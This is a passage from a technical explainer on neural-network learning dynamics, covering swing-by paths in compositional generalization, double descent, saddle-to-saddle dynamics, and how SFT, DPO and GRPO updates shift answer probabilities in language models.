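\begin{aligned}
\frac{dw_{11}}{dt} &= 2a_1 w_{11}(1 - w_{11}) - (a_1 + a_2)\,w_{12}^2\\
\frac{dw_{22}}{dt} &= 2a_2 w_{22}(1 - w_{22}) - (a_1 + a_2)\,w_{12}^2\\
\frac{dw_{12}}{dt} &= w_{12}\Big[(a_1 + a_2) - \tfrac12(3a_1 + a_2)\,w_{11} - \tfrac12(a_1 + 3a_2)\,w_{22}\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

with $a_1 = 2.0025$ for size and $a_2 = 0.5025$ for colour. (Yang and colleagues' equations run at half the speed that their loss implies, which only changes the unit of time.)

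Training goes through three stages:

1. **All entries grow.** While they are tiny, the squares and products are negligible, so each entry grows exponentially. The rate is 4.0 for $w_{11}$, 2.5 for $w_{12}$ and 1.0 for $w_{22}$. The wrong link between size and colour therefore grows faster than the correct response to colour.
2. **The strongest diagonal entry suppresses the off-diagonal one.** If $w_{22}$ is still negligible, the bracket in the last equation turns negative when $w_{11}$ passes $2(a_1 + a_2)/(3a_1 + a_2) \approx 0.77$. From then on, $w_{12}$ shrinks.
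3. **The next diagonal entry grows.** With $w_{12}$ out of the way, $w_{22}$ rises to 1. With more than two concepts, the cycle of growth and suppression repeats.

If the two rates were equal, the threshold for $w_{11}$ would be 1, so $w_{11}$ could not reverse $w_{12}$ before being fully learned. Both diagonal entries would have to suppress $w_{12}$ together. The test error could not rise then, so the detour requires concepts of unequal strength. This is because with $a_1 = a_2 = a$, the whole matrix follows $dW/dt = 2a(W - W^2)$, so the eigenvectors of $W$ stay fixed and every small eigenvalue rises steadily to 1.

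### Why the early progress is partly an illusion

We can see the detour by solving the equations numerically, starting from $w_{11} = w_{22} = 0.05$ and $w_{12} = 0.04$. The correct output is $(2, 1)$.

| Time | $w_{11}$ | $w_{12}$ | $w_{22}$ | Output (size, colour) | Squared distance from the correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | (0.14, 0.13) | 4.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.08 | (1.58, 0.40) | 0.54 |
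| 1.3 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.09 | (1.91, 0.38) | 0.39 |
| 2.2 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.16 | (2.05, 0.30) | 0.50 |
| 4.0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.53 | (2.01, 0.54) | 0.21 |
| 6.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | (2.00, 0.89) | 0.01 |

The output first moves towards the small blue circle, then back towards the small red one, and finally towards the small blue circle again. Yang and colleagues call this pattern swing-by dynamics. The off-diagonal entry peaks when $w_{11}$ is about 0.72 instead of 0.77, because $w_{22}$ is no longer negligible.

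At $t = 1$, the colour output is 0.40. Of this, $2w_{12} \approx 0.31$ comes from the wrong entry, $w_{12} \approx 0.16$, and only 0.08 comes from $w_{22}$. So the model's circle is turning blue mainly because the request includes "small". The same entry would add 0.31 of blue to a small *red* circle, which is in the training set. Gradient descent removes this error, and the small blue circle loses most of its blue too. The model had not yet learned much about colour, and the correction removes nothing it will need later.

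Yang and colleagues checked that the training loss fell steadily throughout. They also plotted the paths of the outputs for the centres of the training clusters, which wandered too, at different times from each other.

False progress also requires the wrong entry to start with the right sign. If $w_{12}$ starts at $-0.04$, every value in that column of the table changes sign, so the colour output at $t = 1$ is $-0.23$. It only improves after that, and the distance from the correct output falls throughout. With random initial weights, both signs are equally likely.

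Yang and colleagues' proofs support the order of the three stages, but not a detour of this size. The proofs assume that the larger rate is more than three times the smaller and that the off-diagonal entries start extremely small. Under these assumptions, the off-diagonal entries always stay below $1/(20d)$, which is 0.025 in two dimensions, whereas $w_{12}$ reaches 0.16 in the example above. The evidence for visible detours therefore comes from simulations.

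Most earlier analyses of deep linear networks chose initial weights that keep the patterns separate, which is like setting $w_{12} = 0$ here. The copying task then has no detour, because each output depends on a single pattern. Saxe's flying salmon could still occur, because that prediction sums several patterns.

### Dimension and initial weights

In experiments with four-layer linear networks, the swing-by was strongest when the data had two dimensions. With 64 dimensions, the test loss fell more slowly for a while but never rose.

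Yang and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that with few concepts, many of the wrong entries can easily start out positive by chance. But this depends on the number of concepts, $s$, which was two in both experiments. The second reason, in the appendix, fits better. If $U$ has $d'$ columns and its entries are independent Gaussians, each diagonal entry of $UU^\top$ is a sum of $d'$ squares, whereas each off-diagonal entry is a sum of $d'$ products that mostly cancel. The off-diagonal entries are therefore typically smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{d'}$. With two columns, they start at about 0.7 of the diagonal ones, close to the ratio in the table above. With 64 columns, they start at about an eighth. If we start $w_{12}$ at 0.006 instead of 0.04, the colour output never falls.

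This mechanism is unlikely to produce a swing-by in a large network, because the wrong links start out weak in wide layers with standard random weights.

### Other networks

Yang and colleagues trained multilayer networks with and without ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces negative values with zero. In most runs, they randomly rotated the data so that the concepts no longer lined up with the input coordinates. Two-layer networks of both kinds followed less regular paths than one-layer models but still learned stronger and more diverse directions first. To check that the results weren't caused by training examples that happened to fall near the test point, they discarded all examples within a certain distance of it. Very few were that close, and the paths hardly changed.

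They also tested whether networks learn simple combinations before complex ones, as the diffusion models of Okawa and colleagues did. Four concepts give 16 possible test points, one for each subset. A two-layer ReLU network never had a lower loss on a combination than on any smaller combination contained in it. This order follows partly from how errors add up. In the one-layer model, starting from zero, the squared error on a combination is the sum of the errors on its concepts, so adding a concept can never reduce it. Okawa's score, which multiplies accuracies, has a similar effect.

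With more concepts, the test loss can fall and rise several times. Yang and colleagues show one run of the two-layer linear model with three descents and another with four. Because they searched for suitable random seeds and chose the signal strengths carefully, these runs prove that multiple descents can happen but don't show that they are common.

### Back to the small blue circles

To test whether the theory applies beyond copying numbers, Yang and colleagues repeated Park and colleagues' circle experiment with diffusion models, again varying the contrast between red and blue. The path for small blue circles bent towards the stronger concept before reaching the correct corner. Its error in concept space followed a curve like the one in the table, and learning slowed roughly exponentially towards the end.

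The rise in error distinguishes the two theories, but the bend alone doesn't, because the one-layer model's path also bends. In an image generator, however, the rise could have another cause. Suppose a model's first images are so vague that the classifier gives each concept a probability of 0.5. The squared distance from the correct corner $(1, 1)$ is then 0.5. If the model next learns to draw clear small red circles, at $(1, 0)$, the squared distance rises to 1 even if the model hasn't wrongly linked size with colour.

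Yang and colleagues averaged the outputs of five runs, which makes the result harder to interpret. If the wrong links start with random signs, their effects, including the false progress, should partly cancel in the average. A more direct test would be to ask each model for small *red* circles early in training. In runs with a swing-by, the circles should come out slightly blue, and the blue should fade as the model gets worse at small blue circles.

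### When the path doesn't return

Under the same equations, the model can also fail to learn the weaker concept. The term $-(a_1 + a_2)w_{12}^2$ lowers $w_{22}$, so a large off-diagonal entry can suppress the response to colour before it develops. Yang and colleagues show a run with three concepts in which this happened to the weakest one, and the output got stuck at a combination of the other two.

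In two dimensions, the extreme case is when all entries start at 0.05. The network then behaves as if it had a single hidden unit, and gradient descent keeps it that way. It learns size but never colour. If $w_{12}$ starts at 0.0499 instead, the model does learn colour, but about four and a half time units later than in the table.

The stuck state is therefore usually temporary. Once the off-diagonal entry has decayed, any nonzero $w_{22}$ grows exponentially, so the model stays stuck forever only if $w_{22}$ is exactly zero. But the delay may last longer than the training run. Park and colleagues also had runs in which ordinary prompts never produced the new combination, but nobody has shown that this delay was the cause.

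### Double descent without label noise

Researchers already called it epoch-wise double descent when test error falls, rises and falls again during training. It usually occurs when some of the training data have false labels and the network is tested on new examples of the same kind. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% false labels. The deepest, with seven layers, learned only the correctly labelled images for the first 100 epochs. It then fitted the false labels while its test loss rose. The test loss began to fall again at about epoch 7,000.

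The first fall and the rise in test loss fit the zig-zag path, since the network switches to predicting the false labels of mislabelled images just as the loss rises. But its predictions on those images then stay at the false labels, so something else must explain the second fall. Kubo and colleagues found that the hidden layers came to represent mislabelled images differently from correctly labelled images of the same class. Correctly classified test images stayed close to the correctly labelled ones. The network could then fit false labels with less harm to its predictions on new images. This separation can't fully explain the second fall, because the five-layer network separated the two groups about as well but had no double descent.

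*Forget Me Not* (2025) gives a different cause, which is that most of the examples the network newly fits late in training are correctly labelled but hard to learn, and fitting them improves its test accuracy. Timing also matters in linear regression. According to *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021), features of different scales can improve and overfit at different times, and their combined effect is an error curve with two descents. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) found further causes that appear only with a second layer, including one that depends on the singular values linking inputs to outputs.

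Yang and colleagues accept that swing-by could count as a special case of epoch-wise double descent. But their theory assumes unlimited, correctly labeled data, so the network has no individual errors to memorize. Its test error rises because it fits the training distribution, which does not contain the test combination.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) offer a broader account of irregular test curves. They split a network into an encoder, which produces the internal representation, and a readout, the final linear layer that turns that representation into an answer. To tell which part causes poor performance, they train a new readout on the same representation and compare its accuracy with the network's own. In grokking, they found that the representation improved slowly from the start while the readout quickly adapted to the training examples. In one case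 of double descent, they traced the irregular curve to a worsening representation and a poorly aligned readout, and attributed both to an unusual training setup. The same comparison could show whether a diffusion model's detour comes from its representation, but this would require a suitable readout for images.

### Waiting near a saddle

Saddle-to-saddle dynamics explains why a network may spend a long time producing the wrong combination. A saddle point is a setting of the parameters where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction, like a mountain pass. Training slows sharply near a saddle, speeds up after leaving it, and may slow again near the next one, so the loss curve alternates between plateaus and sharp drops.

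In the two-dimensional copying task, there is a saddle at $W = 0$, where the model has learned nothing, and another at

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

where it has learned only size. The second one turns the request $(2, 1)$ into $(2, 0)$, the centre of the small red cluster. Concept memorization, in this model, is a stay near that saddle.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) shows that such saddles exist in fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. If a narrow network has a point where the gradient is zero, a wider network has a matching point where it computes the same function. Training can also keep a wide network effectively narrow. For example, two hidden units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. In this theory, a solution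 is simple if a network with few hidden units, convolutional kernels or attention heads could compute it.

The cause of the separate learning stages depends on the architecture. In linear networks, differences between the data's singular values separate the stages, as in Saxe's theory. When Zhang and colleagues made these values equal, all plateaus but the first disappeared. This agrees with the copying task, where equal rates rule out a rise in test error. In a simplified form of attention, the initial weights mainly separate the stages, because the head that starts largest grows much faster than the others. Equal singular values therefore shortened the plateaus without removing them, and adding more heads also shortened them. Larger random initial weights weakened the stages in both architectures.

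The theory doesn't predict a swing-by. It describes the training loss, which never rises under gradient descent with very small steps, and it makes no specific predictions about combinations outside the training set. It needs Yang and colleagues' off-diagonal entries to explain why the test error can fall on the way to a saddle and rise again as the network gets closer.

The mathematics is also incomplete for deep networks. The saddles exist in them too, but Zhang and colleagues analysed the movement between saddles only in certain two-layer networks. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) studied how deep networks with small initial weights leave the first saddle, and found that a single pattern dominates the weights in the deeper layers. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the full sequence of saddles in deeper networks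 as an open problem.

### Swing-by and zig-zag paths

The swing-by and the zig-zag path both start in the right direction and then turn away from it, but have little else in common.

| | Zig-zag path | Swing-by path |
|---|---|---|
| What we plot | Class probabilities for one training example | Concept values of the output for a combination missing from training |
| Why it first approaches the truth | Similar examples have better labels | Wrong links between concepts happen to help |
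| What pulls it aside | The example's own false label | Training on familiar combinations, which removes the wrong links |
| Where it ends | At the false label | At the correct combination, unless training stops early or fails |

Stopping training early can help with mislabelled images, because the early prediction comes from patterns that the image really shares with its neighbours, and more training makes it worse. But a good early output on a new combination may depend on a link that fails elsewhere. Stopping at the first minimum in the table above, at $t = 1.3$, would leave a model that barely responds to colour.

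The paths also require different kinds of model. Liu and colleagues proved that a linear classifier can turn towards false labels, but in the copying task a model needs more than one layer to produce a detour.

The AKG decomposition applies to both kinds of path, since it describes any small gradient step. For the copying task, the output is not a set of probabilities, so $A$ drops out, and the gap $G$ is simply the correct output minus the actual one. In the one-layer model, as in the linear classifier, $K$ depends only on the dot product of the two inputs. The small blue test point has a similarity of 4 to the centre of the small red cluster and 1 to the centre of the large blue cluster, and these similarities give the fast and slow rates. In the two-layer model,

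$$K(x_o, x_u) = (x_u^\top W x_o)\,I + (x_u \cdot x_o)\,W + x_u x_o^\top W + W x_u x_o^\top$$

Every term contains $W$, so the influence between examples depends on what the model has already learned. Ren's explanation of the zig-zag path assumes that the ranking of these influences stays fairly stable and only the gaps need to change. An explanation of swing-by has to track how $K$ changes. The decomposition can describe each step of both paths, but it doesn't derive swing-by. Neither saddle-to-saddle theory nor Chou and colleagues' two-speed account derives both paths.

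## Do these explanations carry over to language models?

A language model repeats the digit classifier's task for each token of an answer. Given the question and the answer so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, which is too many to plot a learning path over all of them. Ren and Sutherland instead extended the AKG decomposition to whole answers and tracked a few kinds of answer to each question.

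### How one answer affects another

Fine-tuning means training a model further after its main training, which is called pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from questions paired with good answers. At each position it predicts the next token from the question and the earlier tokens of the training answer, even if it would have written something else itself. Each position therefore has its own gap, and to first order their effects add up. For position $m$ of some other answer, the change in the log-probabilities is

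$$\Delta \log q_m \approx \eta \sum_{l=1}^{L} \big(I - \mathbf{1}q_m^\top\big)\,K_{m,l}\,\big(e_{y_l} - q_l\big)$$

where $l$ runs over the $L$ positions of the training answer. The input at each position includes the answer so far, so the two answers can belong to the same question.

Ren reports experiments with six models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, which have between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The training sets were 5,000 questions each from Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, two datasets that give a preferred and a rejected answer to every question. Supervised fine-tuning used only the preferred answers. For 500 of the questions, Ren and Sutherland tracked the average log-probability of 14 kinds of response, including these:

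| Response to a training question | Log-probability during fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Its own training answer | Rises throughout |
| A rephrasing of that answer | Rises, then falls |
| A preferred answer to a question from the test set | Rises, then falls |
| The training answer to another training question | Keeps rising, but more slowly |
| An ungrammatical string of words | Falls throughout |

Ren explains the second row by two opposing effects. Learning the training answer raises the probability of similar answers, but because probabilities must sum to one, it also puts downward pressure on every answer except the training answer. He argues that the first effect weakens as the model fits the training answer, and the second then outweighs it.

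A smaller gap would also weaken the push but couldn't reverse its direction by itself, whereas the normalization factor can. Suppose three tokens compete at one position: the training answer's token, a similar one and an unrelated one. Training pushes their logits up in the proportions 1, 0.5 and 0. If their probabilities are $(0.1, 0.1, 0.8)$, the weighted average push is 0.15, and subtracting it gives log-probability changes in the proportions $(0.85, 0.35, -0.15)$. Once the model has learned the training token and the probabilities are $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$, the average push is 0.85 and the changes are $(0.15, -0.35, -0.85)$. The similar token's probability therefore rises at first and later falls, while the unrelated token's falls both times.

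The timing of the falls fits this explanation. Preferred answers from the test set generally started to fall later than random English sentences, which resemble the training answers less closely.

The rephrasings come closest to a zig-zag path. A question has many acceptable answers and the training set supplies one, much as a one-hot label supplies one class for an ambiguous digit. Early training makes other acceptable answers more likely too, and later training concentrates on the one supplied. But nobody knows the true distribution of answers to these questions. The probability of fluent text that didn't answer the question also rose and fell, so the early changes weren't simply a move towards better answers.

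The early phase can still be informative. In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?*, Kang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on mathematics problems and measured accuracy on the training problems before the models began to memorize the solutions. When they prioritized collecting examples on which this accuracy was low, they needed 1.5 to 2 times less data than with other ways of enlarging the training set.

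### Answers to the wrong question

The fourth row of the table shows the surprising result. As a model learns to answer question B, it becomes steadily more likely to give the same answer to question A. Ren points out that two things raise the probability of this answer, its similarity to the correct answer to A and the training on B itself. Only the first applies to a preferred answer from the test set.

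Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could cause some hallucinations, in which a model states something false as if it were true. The model would reuse a phrase that was right in another context. In one of Ren's examples, a program calls a function named "fscore" from a popular software library. The library has no such function, but people use the name when informally discussing the F1 score.

This remains a hypothesis, as Ren acknowledges. If the log-probability of a long answer rises from −300 to −250, the answer becomes $e^{50}$ times as likely, but in practice the model will still never produce it. The danger is that the model will borrow shorter phrases from other answers, and the experiment didn't measure how often this happened.

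### Pushing an answer down can push others down too

Preference training also teaches a model what not to say. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ to the same question, with the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{q(y^+)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \log\frac{q(y^-)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $q_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The gradient pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. Both effects are scaled by $\beta(1-a)$, where $a$ is the value of $\sigma$ in the loss, so they weaken as the model learns to separate the two answers.

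Long DPO training often makes even the preferred answers less likely. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect.

Suppose that a model chooses among four answers with probabilities $(0.70, 0.20, 0.09, 0.01)$, and training pushes down the last one. A gradient step away from answer $y$ changes the logits in proportion to $q - e_y$. A unit step therefore adds

$$(0.70,\ 0.20,\ 0.09,\ -0.99)$$

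to the logits, and softmax turns the result into about $(0.803, 0.139, 0.056, 0.002)$. The rejected answer loses less than 0.01, yet the top answer gains 0.10. Nearly all of that gain comes from the second and third answers, which training was not supposed to penalize. If the second answer is the preferred one, the step has hurt it.

This happens because the step raises each of the other logits in proportion to its current probability. The top answer's logit rises most, which increases the softmax denominator and lowers the probability of everything else. Ren and Sutherland proved two parts of this for a model with fixed features, where only the final layer learns: the penalized answer always loses probability, and the most likely of the other answers always gains it.

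The damage is much smaller if the penalized answer was already likely. Penalizing the first answer with the same unit step changes the probabilities to $(0.595, 0.280, 0.113, 0.012)$, so all three alternatives become more likely.

### When the two forces should cancel

DPO pushes one answer down while pulling another up, and in this simple model the combination undoes the squeezing. Pulling up the second answer, which is the preferred one, and pushing down the fourth with equal strength changes the logits by $(0, 1, 0, -1)$. The probabilities become $(0.523, 0.407, 0.067, 0.003)$, so the preferred answer's probability doubles.

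Ren acknowledges this problem, which Noam Razin and colleagues also pointed out. He replies that real answers are sequences, so the forces cancel fully only while both answers have the same preceding text. The cancellation weakens once the answers diverge.

He tested this with a model that predicts the next of 16 tokens from the previous one, using random sequences. Training only on positive sequences made its predictions flatter. Adding an equal number of equally strong negative steps on other random sequences made them more peaked. The positive steps raised the probability of many different tokens, while the negative steps repeatedly moved probability to whichever token was already likely.

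The language models showed the same pattern. After ten epochs of supervised fine-tuning, Ren and Sutherland switched to DPO with the same learning rate. Almost all the tracked responses then lost probability much faster, including ungrammatical strings unlike anything in the training data. To find out where the probability went, they built a sequence from the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answer. Its probability rose throughout DPO. A similar sequence built on random text also became more likely, so the concentration of probability on the most likely tokens was not limited to the training answers.

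*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews a different explanation, that DPO inevitably lowers the probability of preferred answers because their average log-ratio to the reference model is tied to a KL divergence, a non-negative measure of how much two distributions differ. For answers drawn from the reference model, the average of $\log(q/q_{\text{ref}})$ is minus this divergence, so it can't rise above zero, but preferred answers from other sources can still become more probable.

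*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that steps away from rejected answers increase prediction errors fastest in directions where the loss is most curved, and proposes an optimizer that counteracts this. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model can already distinguish from the preferred ones. DPO's own weakening factor may not shrink the gradients from these easy negatives enough. Both explanations can be true alongside Ren and Sutherland's, since in all three the problem comes from the steps away from rejected answers.

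### Making rejected answers likelier first

If penalizing unlikely answers does the most damage, making those answers more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland therefore ran supervised fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected answers, then ran ordinary DPO. Compared with the usual procedure, other responses lost probability more slowly, and the probability of the sequence of most likely tokens dropped sharply when DPO began. This is the best evidence for the squeezing effect in language models, because they changed the suspected cause and observed a change in its effects.

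They also asked two AI judges to choose between answers from models trained the new way and the usual way. Both kinds of model had two epochs of supervised fine-tuning first. The table gives the share of comparisons that the new method won.

| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The new method started slightly behind the usual one, as we would expect from training on worse answers, and then overtook it. The judges' ratings all favored the new method in the end but differed on the size of the improvement. Both methods still produced some degenerate text, such as endless repetition, but the new one produced less.

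The method is also risky if the rejected answers are harmful, because it first teaches the model to give them. Ren suggests training on a varied set of acceptable answers instead. Another option is to have the model write the answers it will be penalized for, so that they are likely from the start. This may explain why such "on-policy" versions of DPO often work better, but they need someone or something to judge each new answer.

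### Wrong answers with correct steps

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning popular for mathematics and programming, already works this way. The model writes several answers to a question, and a checker gives each one a reward $r$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Every token in an answer is then pulled up or pushed down according to the answer's advantage,

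$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

(This $A$ is unrelated to the normalization factor.) If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found that a GRPO update can fail to make correct answers more likely. They updated models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters once on a single question, measured how the log-probability of the correct answers changed, and reset the model before the next question. For some questions it hardly rose, and for others it fell. When they left the wrong answers out of the update, the gains were much larger for most questions, often several times as large. A few questions did better with the wrong answers included.

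The smallest gains occurred where the wrong answers were nearly right, such as one that gave the correct result in the wrong format. GRPO penalizes every token of such an answer equally, including the correct steps it shares with correct answers. If all eight answers in the example above contained the same correct step, the two pulls toward it and the six pushes away from it would cancel exactly.

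To find the tokens responsible, Deng and colleagues needed a cheap estimate of how training on one token affects another. They used

$$\big[(e_o - q_o)\cdot(e_n - q_n)\big]\,(h_o \cdot h_n)$$

where $o$ is a token in a correct answer, $n$ is a token in a wrong one, and $h$ is the model's final internal vector just before each token. The first factor compares the gaps. The second is the similarity from the linear classifier, with internal vectors in place of pixels. If the average over all tokens in the correct answers is high, penalizing token $n$ hurts those answers.

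Ren reports that this score helped predict which questions would be worst affected. Of the ten questions with the highest scores, five or six were among the ten worst affected, compared with about two expected by chance. Weakening the penalty on high-scoring tokens increased the gains for correct answers more than weakening it on the same number of random tokens did.

The effect on mathematical ability is less certain. In all five comparisons with ordinary GRPO, the method raised the average score on five benchmarks by 0.8 to 2.4 points. But the average counts every benchmark equally, and some have very few questions. For the largest, 3-billion-parameter model, the whole improvement is equivalent to five more correct answers on AMC, which has 40 questions. That model got worse on two of the larger tests, MATH500 and Olympiad.

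Wrong answers are also useful for training. Leaving them out completely lowered one model's average score from 41.1 to 39.8, even though it made the correct training answers more likely.

### Which grammar rule does a model learn?

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already knows a language. To study how such knowledge forms, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers from scratch on artificial English with a vocabulary of 72. One task was to turn statements into questions. For "the dog can chase the cat that can't swim", a model can follow either of two rules:

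- **The linear rule** moves the first auxiliary verb to the front.
- **The hierarchical rule** moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

The linear and hierarchical rules both give "can the dog chase the cat that can't swim?" They differ for "the dog that can't swim can run", which the linear rule turns into "can't the dog that swim can run?" All the training questions fit both rules, and the test used sentences where only the hierarchical rule works.

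A second task in the same training set, copying statements, determined which rule the models learned. None of the 50 random seeds led to the hierarchical rule when the training set had no centre-embedded statements, in which a clause interrupts the main one as in the second dog sentence. Most runs learned the rule when all the statements were centre-embedded. The models evidently learned something about sentence structure from copying and applied it to questions. All of them were perfect on questions like those in training, so ordinary test accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

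When the training data mixed both kinds of statement, runs with different seeds learned different rules. In some runs, accuracy on the unfamiliar questions never stopped swinging up and down, while accuracy on familiar ones stayed at 100%. Qin and colleagues measured this instability as the average change in accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. Stable runs ended with accuracy close to 0% or 100% on the unfamiliar questions, so each had learned a single rule.

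Variety also mattered. When the centre-embedded statements had fewer than five different sentence structures, the models applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. This resembles concept memorization in image generators. Training was unstable with roughly 5 to 20 structures. The models reliably learned the general rule when there were at least 50.

The swings have a different cause from swing-by dynamics, although in both, performance on unfamiliar inputs improves and worsens during training. Swing-by comes from wrong links between concepts, which training gradually removes. Here two rules fit the training questions equally well, and a training run can keep moving between them. Qin and colleagues also caution that results from such controlled data may not apply to larger models that learn many tasks at once.

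### Following features through pre-training

In large-scale pre-training, nobody has a list of the rules or concepts in the data, so researchers look for changes inside the network. One way to locate stages of learning is to estimate the learning coefficient, a quantity from singular learning theory. It measures how quickly the volume of parameter settings with a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks as $\varepsilon$ decreases. For the loss $w^2$, the range of $w$ with a loss below $\varepsilon$ has width $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, and for $w^4$ it has width $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so the learning coefficients are $1/2$ and $1/4$. A lower coefficient means that more settings work nearly as well as the best one. A change in the estimated coefficient between checkpoints suggests that the network has reorganized, but doesn't show what it has learned.

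A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once, so that a feature in one checkpoint can be matched with the same feature in another. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to follow features through pre-training. They found that most features began to form around one particular point, and that more complex ones formed later. They describe two phases, in which the model first learns statistical patterns and then learns features.

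*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) also found that features in Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters appeared, disappeared and reorganized about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. By the end of that 1%, a group of about 50 lasting features was already largely in place.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, connected features to a specific ability, making verbs agree with their subjects. They studied three models with about a billion parameters each. In Pythia, accuracy rose from near chance after 128 million training tokens to over 90% after 4 billion. For each of 16,384 features in the middle layer, they estimated the indirect effect (IE), which is how much removing the feature would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb. They then compared checkpoints by each one's share of the total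 effect:

$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_{c'}|}$$

A feature that detected the word fragment "-ans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, so it mattered mostly early on. Another that detected nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance", had shares of 0.00, 0.18 and 0.82. In general, detectors for particular fragments gave way to detectors for grammatical categories, and this shift continued long after accuracy had levelled off.

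The shares use absolute values, so a feature that harmed agreement early and helped just as much later would look the same as one that helped throughout. Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients and labelled the features by hand, which they acknowledge is somewhat subjective.

This is evidence that concepts become more abstract during pre-training, but not that the model learns to combine them in new ways. To test for that, the researchers would have to keep certain combinations out of the training data, as Park and colleagues did with small blue circles, and evaluate the model on them at every checkpoint.

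Feature sharing between languages in BLOOM, a multilingual model, followed a path that resembles a detour. Bayazit and colleagues counted how many of the ten most important features for agreement were shared between languages. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens, then rose well above its starting level by 341 billion. But performance on the task was about the same at the last two checkpoints, so the dip was a change in how the model handled agreement, not a temporary loss of the ability. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages throughout, and most of the features Hindi did share detected punctuation and brackets.

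## Where do the explanations break down?

Ren's explanations of image classifiers and language models rest on a first-order formula, so they need training steps that change the network only slightly. In the earlier three-class example, $\eta k$ was 0.1 and the formula's error was 0.0004. With $\eta k = 6$, the same gap changes the logits by $(4, -2, -2)$. The formula predicts a probability of 1.67 for the first class and −0.33 for each of the others, whereas softmax gives 0.995 for the first. In the log form, adding 4 to $\log(1/3)$ implies a probability of 18, which is even further off.

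We can fix this case by using the formula only for the logits and then applying softmax. This works because the example assumes that the logits change linearly with the parameters. In a deep network they don't, and softmax can't correct the resulting error.

### Training at the edge of stability

The largest stable gradient step depends on how sharply the loss curves. The sharpness, $S$, is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. For a loss of $\frac12 S x^2$, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1 - \eta S$. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $S = 190$, $x$ changes sign at every step but its magnitude shrinks by 10%. With $S = 210$, the magnitude grows by 10% per step and is more than 100 times as large after 50 steps. The magnitude grows whenever $S$ is above $2/\eta$, which is 200 here.

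In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) studied full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole training set. They found that sharpness usually rose to this threshold, $2/\eta$, then stayed at or just above it. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. Smaller steps would avoid this regime, but training would need many more of them. For one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, staying below the threshold would have taken at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a larger step size.

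At the edge, the terms that the AKG decomposition drops are no longer small. To second order, a step changes the loss by

$$-\eta \lVert g \rVert^2 + \tfrac12 \eta^2\, g^\top H g$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ the Hessian. If the gradient points in the sharpest direction, the second term is $\frac12\eta^2 S \lVert g \rVert^2$. When $S = 2/\eta$, this equals $\eta\lVert g \rVert^2$ and cancels the first term completely. A first-order account predicts progress in that direction, while the network just bounces back and forth.

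The picture of forces can also fail where the formula is exact. Suppose a model's output $f$ is linear in its parameters, and it trains on one example with the loss $\frac12(f-y)^2$. Each step multiplies the gap $f-y$ by $1 - \eta k$. With $\eta k = 2.1$, the gap goes from 1 to −1.1 and then to 1.21. The formula gives these values correctly, but the label's "pull" is a misleading description because each step overshoots the label and leaves the prediction farther from it than before.

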